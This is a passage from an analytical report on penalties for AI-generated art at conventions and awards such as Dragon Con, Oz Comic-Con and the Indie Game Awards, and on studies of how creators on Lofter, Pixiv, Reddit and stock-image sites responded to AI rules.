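Girdwood asks whether exhibitors caught out by a filter will get the same understanding. The policy suggests they would at least get a chance to remove the product. The first test in the main halls will be at the next show, from 4 to 6 June 2027.

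Participants can also penalise organisers. In the same month, the fighting-game player SonicFox withdrew from an event that had used generative AI. In *SonicFox, Forever A Real One, Pulls Out Of Event*, Grayson (2026) quotes the player's self-description as "a forgiving person" who still thought there should be consequences. Organisers who depend on well-known guests have reason to fear such withdrawals, but they probably won't miss a small exhibitor who stays away.

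### Rules at other conventions

MCM Comic Con, which runs a large show in London, has a rule much like UK Games Expo's. Its *AI Policy* prohibits products whose creative work is "wholly or substantially generated" with AI, and lists pictures, writing, music and computer code. It allows spellcheckers, accessibility tools, image upscalers and basic photo filters if people remain in charge of the core creative process. An exhibitor who made the Killer Board Games graphic might therefore have had a defence at MCM, depending on what the filter did.

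MCM's penalties are less clearly ordered. An exhibitor "may be asked" to remove the products "and/or" may be disqualified, so the organisers could start with either. According to the policy, the company embraces AI in other parts of its business. That is consistent with a rule about creative work, but it won't satisfy artists who object to AI companies altogether.

Chan includes Gen Con, a major American tabletop convention, among those that ban AI-generated products, but the rules Chan links to are for Gen Con's art show and don't necessarily bind game publishers in the exhibit hall. San Diego Comic-Con's ban also applies only to its art show. Visitors who hear that a convention "bans AI" may expect the ban to cover the whole event.

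Dragonmeet, a London tabletop convention, adopted its ban shortly before the 2026 UK Games Expo, where Rowan, Rook & Decard held it up as an example. Geek Native calls both the Dragonmeet and MCM bans strict, although MCM's threshold allows a fair amount of AI assistance. Airecon, a games convention in Harrogate, had no published restriction on AI in June 2026. A publisher could therefore sell an AI-illustrated game at Airecon but not at Dragonmeet.

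Los Angeles Comic Con has the clearest graduated penalty of these events. An artist who breaks its Artist Alley rule may receive one written warning and must immediately take the material off the table. A second violation may lead to removal from the event without a refund. The written warning gives both sides a record if they later disagree about whether the artist knew the rule.

### Dragon Con

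Dragon Con's organisers removed a vendor on 1 September 2025, the last day of that year's convention, after other vendors complained online over the weekend about its booth selling AI images. According to Plagiarism Today, staff told the booth's operators to leave, and a police officer escorted them out after they at first refused.

Muddy Colors (2025), relying on other reports of the incident, explains that police were there to make sure the vendor left without trouble, although some headlines gave the impression that they had acted against AI art. Selling the pictures broke the convention's rules but was not a reason for arrest.

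It was unclear from early reports whether the vendor's contract prohibited AI or how the organisers had reached their decision. Dragon Con later said in a statement to Deseret News that all its vendors had signed contracts agreeing not to sell AI-generated art. It said that when the organisers learned of the suspicion, they asked the vendor for videos and other materials showing how she worked, and that these "clearly showed that she had used AI".

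This is a better procedure than many accused artists get, because the organisers asked for process evidence before deciding. They have not published the materials, so outsiders have only their description of what the videos showed. The vendor is not known to have disputed that description. In a message to another seller, she boasted about her weekend's sales and called her critics "losers". She later made her Instagram account private.

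The boast points to a weakness in the penalty. The vendor had already traded for most of the convention, so removing her on the last day cost her only part of one day's sales. The publicity probably cost her much more, but the organisers did not control it.

Other conventions reacted quickly. GalaxyCon announced a "zero tolerance" ban on AI art at all its shows, as Graphic Policy's *GalaxyCon Announces a Sweeping AI Art Ban* (2025) reported two days later. FanX, a convention in Salt Lake City, told its vendors that it would not allow AI art and offered refunds to exhibitors who had planned to sell it, according to Axios' *FanX bans AI art from vendor floor* (2025). By 5 September one vendor had dropped out, though FanX's founder, Dan Farr, did not know whether the new rule was why.

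Farr thought detection software was often wrong. He planned to rely on an honour code and to ask artists to show their process if someone raised a concern. He also hoped a firm policy would prevent a witch hunt. The refund was a sensible addition because it gave people who used AI an inexpensive way to leave before anyone accused them.

Organisers may find it harder to apply such rules to companies that sponsor the event. In August 2025, protesters at FanExpo Canada gathered at a booth where Bell, a telecommunications company and major sponsor, used AI to generate portraits of visitors. Somebody called the police on the protesters, most of whom agreed to leave in exchange for a talk with the booth's manager. Plagiarism Today commented that closing a small booth is much less risky than turning away a sponsor, which is hard to dispute.

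### Oz Comic-Con

The incident at Oz Comic-Con in Brisbane in September 2026 is a much weaker example of a convention enforcing an AI rule. *'Man Banned From Oz Comic-Con After Biting Incident'* (Plunkett, 2026) summarises a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC. On the Sunday afternoon, an artist who was also selling at the show confronted a stallholder and accused him of selling AI-generated images. He swore at her, and a friend of hers, who had been filming, shoved him. The stallholder then allegedly bit the friend's arm, pushed the artist to the ground and kicked her.

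*Oz Comic-Con Biting Incident over AI* (Brett, 2026) confirms that police went to the convention centre. The organisers said they had banned "all parties" from the venue and future events. Nobody has established whether the stallholder's pictures were AI-generated, and the bans followed a fight, so they aren't evidence either way.

Oz Comic-Con's *Artist Alley Package Criteria and Rules* reserve Artist Alley for handmade art that the seller designed and produced. If the stall was there, the artist could have reported it to the organisers as a possible breach, whether or not the rules mentioned AI. She went to the stall herself instead, which left the organisers to judge a fight. They gave the same ban to the person who asked the question, the person who shoved and the person who allegedly bit. That may have been the quickest way to deal with an argument about who started it, but the penalty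 was not proportionate to what each person did.

### The Indie Game Awards

The Indie Game Awards, run by the company Six One Indie, withdrew two prizes from *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* in December 2025. The A.V. Club reported that the awards' rule made games "developed using generative AI" ineligible for nomination. That wording covers AI use during development as well as in the finished game.

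The evidence had been public for months. Soon after the game's release in April, players found what looked like generated images on a pillar covered in posters. The studio, Sandfall Interactive, replaced the texture and described the original in the patch notes as a placeholder, a temporary image used until the final one is ready. In an interview with the newspaper El País that summer, co-founder François Meurisse said the studio had used some AI, "but not much". According to PC Gamer, the El País article now includes a statement that nothing in the game was made with generative AI.

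The organisers said that Sandfall had agreed, when it submitted the game, that it had used no generative AI in development. On the day of the ceremony, the studio confirmed that it had used AI art in production. GamesBeat quotes the organisers as saying that this disqualified the game. Video Games Chronicle's *Clair Obscur* reported that the organisers gave Game of the Year to *Blue Prince* instead, and Debut Game to *Sorry We're Closed*, which had come second.

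Sandfall's best defence was that it had removed the pictures within five days of release. That would have helped under a rule about the finished game, since the judges were presumably considering a version without them, but it didn't help under a rule about development. The declaration also gave the organisers a statement that the studio's own account contradicted. Without it, the dispute would have been about one pillar in a very large game.

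The penalty still looks severe for so little AI art, but the rule allowed nothing milder because a game was either eligible or not. The organisers could have avoided much of the embarrassment by searching for the game's title and "AI" before they announced the winners. A committee with a handful of finalists has time to do this, unlike an app store with thousands of releases.

Jurors can also penalise AI use that no rule prohibits. In November 2026, some members of the Independent Games Festival's jury announced that they would no longer vote for games that used generative AI in development, even for programming (Kleffmann, 2026, *Some IGF Jury Members Decline to Vote*). A developer who loses a prize this way may not know it, and can't appeal because nobody has accused them of breaking a rule.

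### The Pokémon and Golden Demon contests

In June 2024 the Pokémon Company disqualified several of the 300 quarter-finalists in its contest to illustrate a Pokémon card. Fans had complained that some of the pictures looked AI-generated. They also suspected that one person had entered several of them under variations of the same name.

The company said the entrants had violated the contest rules, without naming them or mentioning AI, and promised to choose replacements. Multiple entries under different names are much easier to prove than AI use, so the company may not have needed to decide how the pictures were made. Because the announcement was vague, the entrants avoided a formal finding that they had used AI, but they had no specific charge to answer in public. Fans still took the announcement as confirmation of their suspicions.

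Golden Demon is Games Workshop's contest for painting its Warhammer miniatures. One of the winning entries in 2024 stood in front of an AI-generated backdrop. The painter acknowledged this, and the contest's rules did not forbid AI at the time. Games Workshop let the award stand and changed the rules for later contests.

Letting the painter keep the prize was fairer to the painter than taking it back, but it was hard on competitors who had painted their backdrops by hand. SFWA, by contrast, applied a new disqualification rule for the Nebula Awards to a year that was nearly over.

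### Comparing the penalties

These penalties differ a lot in how much they cost the person punished and in whether the organisers can put a mistake right.

| Penalty | Example | What the person loses | Can the organisers undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund before the event | FanX | A place at one show | Yes, while the space is free |
| Order to remove an item | First step at UK Games Expo and Los Angeles Comic Con | Sales of that item | Partly; it can go back on the table |
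| Removal from the event | Dragon Con | The remaining sales, and perhaps the fee | No, once the show is over |
| Ban from future shows | Oz Comic-Con, after a fight | Later sales and contacts | Yes, for shows still to come |
| Disqualification during judging | Pokémon contest | The chance of a prize | Yes, until judging ends |
| Withdrawal of a prize | Indie Game Awards | The title and some reputation | Only by taking it from the new winner |

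The cost of removal to an exhibitor depends heavily on when it happens. Suppose a stand at a three-day show costs £600 and makes £900 a day in sales. If the organisers wrongly close it on the first morning, the exhibitor loses £2,700 in sales, and a refund of the fee covers less than a quarter of that. If they correctly close a stand selling AI art on the last morning, its owner keeps £1,800 from the first two days. Organisers therefore have a good reason to act early, but that is when they have had the least time to look at evidence.

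Ordering an exhibitor to put one item under the table is a reasonable response to that problem. It limits the harm to buyers while the organisers ask for sketches or files, and an innocent exhibitor can go on selling everything else. Organisers could also check work when they allot the stands, which would keep any mistake private and leave months to correct it.

UK Games Expo and Los Angeles Comic Con both wrote graduated penalties into their rules, but none of the cases above shows an organiser using one. Dragon Con's published account describes examining the evidence and then sending the vendor away, with no mention of an offer to let her stay if she took the pictures down. The two contests that punished entrants disqualified them outright.

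Graduated penalties are harder to apply to prizes, because a committee must either withdraw an award or let it stand. It could still bar a game with a generated texture from an art award but let it compete for music or writing awards. It could also treat a false declaration more severely than a small, admitted use of AI. The Indie Game Awards' rule allowed neither distinction, and the Nebula rule has much the same problem.

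Repeat offences are also hard to track when shows are annual and each organiser keeps its own records. A vendor banned from one convention can apply to another, whose staff may not know about the ban. Dragon Con's vendor became notorious enough for other organisers to recognise the name, but someone who quietly removes a few prints after a warning could start again with a clean record in the next city.

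## What the rules changed in the communities that adopted them

The number of AI-generated posts that moderators remove can't show by itself whether a ban reduced AI content, because it depends on how much they catch as well as on how much people post. Suppose a subreddit removes 100 AI posts in January and 50 in June. If its moderators catch half of all AI posts in both months, the number posted fell from 200 to 100. If they catch half in January but only a tenth in June because image generators have improved, the number posted rose from 200 to 500. Some of the removed posts were probably human-made too. Moderators' impressions that AI posts declined after a new rule have the same weakness.

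Researchers can partly avoid the problem by measuring what human creators do, such as how often established artists post, how many newcomers join and how much sellers sell. They also need a comparison group, because people post more or less for many reasons. Researchers usually use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a group the event barely affected from the change in the group it did affect. If illustrators post 15% less after an event and comic artists on the same site post 5% less, researchers attribute about 10 percentage points of the illustrators' decline to the event. This works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the event.

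### Lofter and Graffiti Kingdom

Two Chinese art platforms made opposite decisions about AI within two weeks. On 22 February 2023, Graffiti Kingdom, a site for illustrators, banned AI-generated artwork and said it would review older uploads and punish violations. On 6 March, the larger creative site Lofter launched a tool that generated profile pictures from written prompts. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* (Huang, Fu and Ghose, 2026) used the two events to estimate how creators respond to a platform's position on AI.

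Each decision affected everyone on the platform at once, so there were no unaffected members to compare them with. The researchers instead compared creators with people who had joined a few months earlier, at the same stage of membership. For example, someone who first posted a year before Lofter launched its tool reached their thirteenth month just after the launch. People who had joined 15 to 19 months before the launch had already passed that stage, so the researchers could use their activity in that month to estimate what would have happened without the tool. The main samples covered about 140,000 creators on Lofter and 24,000 on Graffiti Kingdom.

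Creators on Lofter posted about 23% fewer works than expected in the first month after the launch, and about 45% fewer in each of the next two. Creators on Graffiti Kingdom posted about 19% more in the first month after the ban (plausible range 4% to 35%). The estimate for the second month was 13%, with less certainty, and by the third month the researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero.

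Those percentages come from one of several versions of the analysis. In all of them, activity fell on Lofter and rose at first on Graffiti Kingdom, but the size and duration of the rise varied. In one version, activity rose by only about 1% and the increase wore off within roughly a month, while in a comparison with the same months of 2022, the increase kept growing. When the researchers followed creators for six months, the rise was small but still detectable. In a conference summary of the study, Fu (2026) wrote that activity increased "at least in the short term", which seems about as much as the figures support.

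The decline on Lofter was largest among popular creators, those who disliked AI, and those who also posted on other platforms. Creators who posted objections to AI mostly worried that it would replace them, thought its pictures were poor, or said it infringed copyright.

Lofter withdrew the generator after two days, but creators were still posting less six months later. Competition from the tool's pictures can hardly explain the drop, because almost nobody had time to use it. By mid-March the company had apologised twice and said that a rule against presenting AI work as original was in force, but activity evidently did not return to normal. Huang and colleagues conclude that creators were responding to what the launch implied about their future on the platform. They think the way a platform introduces AI can influence whether contributors stay, according to NYU Stern's *When Adding is Subtracting*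 (2026).

The Lofter result is therefore about a company's product launch and the backlash to it, and can't be used to predict what happens when a community lets members post AI pictures. The Graffiti Kingdom result does concern a ban, but it measures how much people posted, not how much AI art remained on the site undetected. Both estimates could also include the effects of other events in early 2023. The researchers looked for other AI announcements from the two platforms and five competitors and found none that would explain the results.

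A creator who posts less on one site may be posting elsewhere. In *Hiding From Generative AI*, Lin (2024) found signs of this after DeviantArt launched its DreamUp generator and briefly opted members in to AI training in November 2022. Lin followed 6,835 artists whose work had appeared in the site's daily featured section. Digital artists who didn't use AI then published 21% fewer works on the site than expected from the output of craft artists, who make things like jewellery and dolls and are less threatened by image generators.

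Lin found no comparable fall on Instagram among the 1,467 artists who also used it. These artists seem to have kept making pictures but kept some of them off DeviantArt. The same may be true of the Lofter creators who used several platforms. This makes little difference to the site that loses the pictures, but a drop in uploads doesn't necessarily mean an equal drop in the amount of art people make.

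### Pixiv

For *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media*, Wei and Tyson (2024) collected 15.2 million works posted on Pixiv from January 2022 to early January 2024. Pixiv allows AI pictures if creators label them, and 2.5 million of the works had that label.

New works rose from a peak of about 130,000 a week to about 200,000 between October 2022 and May 2023, an increase of more than 50%. The total number of comments stayed about the same, so the average work received about a third fewer. AI pictures received about 20% of views in 2023, roughly 8 percentage points less than their share of uploads, and only 12% of comments. But in April 2023 they received 32% of bookmarks, which users add to save a picture. Some users evidently liked AI pictures but rarely commented on them.

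The subjects also changed. The share of adult works rose from about 20% to more than 30%, and the share tagged for female characters rose from 41% to 53%. Labels let users filter out AI pictures but don't preserve the site's overall mix of subjects.

Fewer people joined Pixiv to post human-made work in the early months of 2023 than in the same period of 2022. Wei and Tyson counted 66,463 such newcomers, down from 69,326. They report a 4.3% decrease, but their counts give 4.1%. A drop this small could be ordinary variation between years, and the study doesn't include earlier years that would show how much variation is normal. Newcomers who posted AI pictures without the label would also have been counted as posting human-made work, which would hide part of any real decline.

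The number of new creators recovered after Pixiv tightened its rules in May 2023, and Wei and Tyson suggest that looser rules may have discouraged newcomers. But weekly uploads, including human-made work, fell by about 10% at the same time, which they attribute to artists leaving in protest over AI. Their before-and-after study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the new rules caused the recovery or whether they came too late for the artists who left.

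The launch of NovelAI's image generator in October 2022 brought a flood of anime-style pictures to Pixiv, but the tool was poorly suited to comics, in which a character has to look the same from panel to panel. AI soon accounted for about 22% of illustrations and only 4% of comics. Kim and colleagues therefore used established comic artists as a comparison group for established illustrators.

Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to those of comic artists, and bookmarks per illustration fell by around 30%. Illustrators who linked to commercial sites cut their uploads by 14.3%, compared with 9.4% for those who didn't. The most prolific 1% reduced their uploads by about 15%, while the less productive half posted about 7% more. Kim and colleagues speculate that some less experienced artists used AI for sketches or details. They warn that studies limited to prominent artists, such as Lin's,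 may exaggerate the average effect.

Wei and Tyson found that people with older accounts stayed as active as before, which looks inconsistent with a 10% fall. The results probably differ because the methods do. A count of active members can stay level if comic artists post more while illustrators post less, or if illustrators would otherwise have become more active.

Kim's study shows that labels and filters did not stop AI pictures from drawing attention away from illustrators. It can't show whether they reduced the harm, because Pixiv introduced them within weeks of NovelAI's launch, leaving no long period of unlabelled AI work for comparison. The data also stop in March 2023, before the stricter rules. Kim and colleagues suggest putting AI work on separate pages and limiting mass uploads, but their study doesn't test either measure. Pixiv has since restricted mass uploads.

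### Art subreddits

Reddit offers a more direct comparison because only some of its art communities ban AI images. Matatov and colleagues classified 24 of the 57 art subreddits they studied as banning AI images and 33 as having no rule on them. In 2022 and 2023, posts that the poster declared to be AI, or that a commenter suspected of being AI, made up 0.49% of image posts in both groups.

The two groups also followed similar trends. Declared AI posts peaked around August 2022, when Stable Diffusion came out, and then declined. Comments voicing suspicion of AI use started rising later and stayed fairly common for longer. People may have lost interest in posting AI pictures or stopped admitting to them.

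Bans may have reduced AI work even though subreddits with and without them had equal shares of it. Communities that attract a lot of AI work are more likely to ban it, so a ban could have brought their share down to the level found elsewhere. Matatov and colleagues also didn't know when each ban began, so they counted a subreddit that adopted one late in 2023 as having a ban for the whole period. This would make the two groups look more alike than they were.

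The groups differed more in how many newcomers posted again. First-time posters made about a quarter of the declared AI posts, compared with less than 7% of all image posts. Where AI was banned, 8.6% of newcomers whose first post was a declared AI picture posted again at least a month later, compared with 23.5% of newcomers in general. Where there was no rule, the figures were nearly equal, at 17.8% and 18.7%.

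Those figures suggest that bans discouraged people who arrived with AI pictures, which is presumably what the moderators wanted. Some may have left because moderators removed their posts, and others because members were rude to them. Some may also have come back but stopped declaring their AI pictures. About half of the later image posts by people who returned to either kind of community were openly AI-generated.

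Accusations of AI use grew harsher, particularly in communities without a rule. In those communities, 28% of comments suspecting AI were negative in tone in the first three months of 2023, compared with 51% in the last three months. Where AI was banned, the share rose from 39% to 42%. Members who dislike AI can report a picture if a rule forbids it, but without a rule they can do little except complain to the artist, which may explain part of the change. Moderators in communities with bans may also have deleted more of the offending posts before arguments could develop.

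Posts suspected of being AI-generated tended to have more comments and upvotes than others. This is partly because a post needs at least one comment to be suspected, but it also means that artists whose work becomes popular are more exposed to accusations.

This evidence doesn't show how much AI work art subreddits contain now. The count leaves out pictures that nobody declared or questioned, and since 2023 generators have improved and many more subreddits have adopted AI rules. More recent counts from other kinds of site, such as Steam's disclosures, are far higher. But Steam doesn't ban AI, so its figures are a poor guide to a drawing forum that removes posts when people admit to using it.

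### Human sellers after marketplaces admitted AI images

Stock-image marketplaces sell photographs and illustrations to businesses, journalists and bloggers. In December 2022, one of the largest announced that it would accept AI images if sellers labelled them. It kept its ban on AI in "editorial" images, which include pictures of real brands. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) compared 1,445 search terms open to AI images with 395 brand terms, such as Starbucks, where the ban remained.

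Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, gives newer estimates of the changes in the categories that admitted AI.

| Measure | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | Up 136% | Down 15% |
| Active artists | Up 47% | Down 29% |
| Sales | Up 82% | Down 28% |

The marketplace and its customers benefited from the change, but human sellers as a group were worse off. The missing 29% includes artists who switched entirely to AI as well as those who left. The average quality of images made without AI rose by 2%, which suggests that the weaker sellers stopped selling them. Quality here means roughly how likely an image is to sell, so work that other artists admire but customers don't buy would score low.

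Human artists started to cut back during the six months between the new policy's announcement and the date it took effect, making about 14% fewer images than predicted from the brand categories. As on Lofter, creators responded to the company's decision before it exposed them to much competition.

Output of human-made images fell more in categories that mostly show objects and places (about 23%) than in those that mostly show people (about 17%). The marketplace requires a signed release for any picture with a recognisable person, which may have made AI portraits harder to sell. Goldberg and Lam found that niche categories were at particular risk of being taken over almost completely by AI.

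This marketplace enforced its labels more strictly than many art sites do. Staff and software screened every upload, and a seller who lied about using AI could lose the account and every image in it. Human sellers still lost ground, and the study can't show whether they would have lost more without labels, because the marketplace required one on every AI image.

In an article from Stanford GSB, the business school where he works, Goldberg says that sellers who were already less competitive are "being squeezed out of this platform" and that he isn't sure whether this is bad. He and Lam conclude that their findings don't support banning AI images. That is reasonable for a business that supplies customers with pictures, but an art forum whose members come to see each other's work would have more reason to worry about losing over a quarter of its human artists.

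Sellers who take commissions may have had a different experience. In *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023) compared anime and wallpaper commissions on a Chinese art platform before and after NovelAI's anime generator leaked online. Anime prices fell, but orders and total revenue rose, and most of the gain went to artists who were already on the platform.

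Both results can be right because the two marketplaces work differently. A commission is made for one customer, and the artist can lower the price if AI makes the work faster. On the stock site, the company sets the prices, so human sellers couldn't compete by charging less, and an AI image could replace theirs directly. Zhang and colleagues studied only the first months of widespread image generation, so their findings may not hold for current tools.

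### Which findings are causal

The table covers the evidence for each study and whether it can show that one thing caused another.

| Study | What changed | Comparison group | Is the finding causal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, Graffiti Kingdom | The site banned AI art | Earlier members at the same stage | Yes for an initial rise in activity; its size is uncertain |
| Huang and colleagues, Lofter | The site launched a generator | Earlier members at the same stage | Yes, for the launch and backlash together |
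| Lin, DeviantArt | The site launched a generator and opted artists in to training | Craft artists | Yes, for prominent artists |
| Kim and colleagues, Pixiv | An outside company launched a generator | Comic artists | Yes, for the generator but not for Pixiv's rules |
| Goldberg and Lam, stock images | The site admitted labelled AI images | Categories where the ban remained | Yes, for admitting AI images |
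| Zhang and colleagues, commissions | A generator leaked | Wallpaper commissions | Yes, for the leak, if the two markets are comparable |
| Wei and Tyson, Pixiv | AI pictures arrived and the rules changed | None | No |
| Matatov and colleagues, Reddit | Some communities banned AI at unknown dates | Communities without a rule | No |

Upload trends can be badly misleading without a comparison group. Porres and Gomez-Villa (2024), in *At the edge of a generative cultural precipice*, sampled 250 artists with large followings and found that uploads fell on ArtStation and rose on DeviantArt. They split the artists into "seniors", who had posted before January 2022, and "juniors", who had posted only since. Uploads by seniors fell and uploads by juniors rose. But juniors by definition started with no uploads, and any group of established members shrinks as some lose interest, so the same pattern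 could appear without image generators. The researchers acknowledge that the data need a more thorough analysis.

Only two of the causal findings concern a rule about AI work that members or sellers submit. On Graffiti Kingdom, posting rose modestly, and possibly only briefly, after a ban. On the stock-image site, human artists fared better in the categories that kept the ban than in those that dropped it. Some sellers may have moved from the categories without the ban to those with it, which would exaggerate the difference, but Goldberg and Lam got similar results after adjusting for such spillovers.

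Both findings suggest that bans can help keep human creators active, at least on commercial platforms in the first year or so of image generators. Neither measures how many people broke the ban. To measure that on Reddit, researchers would need the date each subreddit adopted its rule and a way of estimating AI posts that works equally well before and after that date. Matatov and colleagues propose studying communities immediately before and after a rule change, which would solve the problem of dates. Estimating AI posts is harder, because a ban gives people a reason to hide the signs of AI use that researchers would count.
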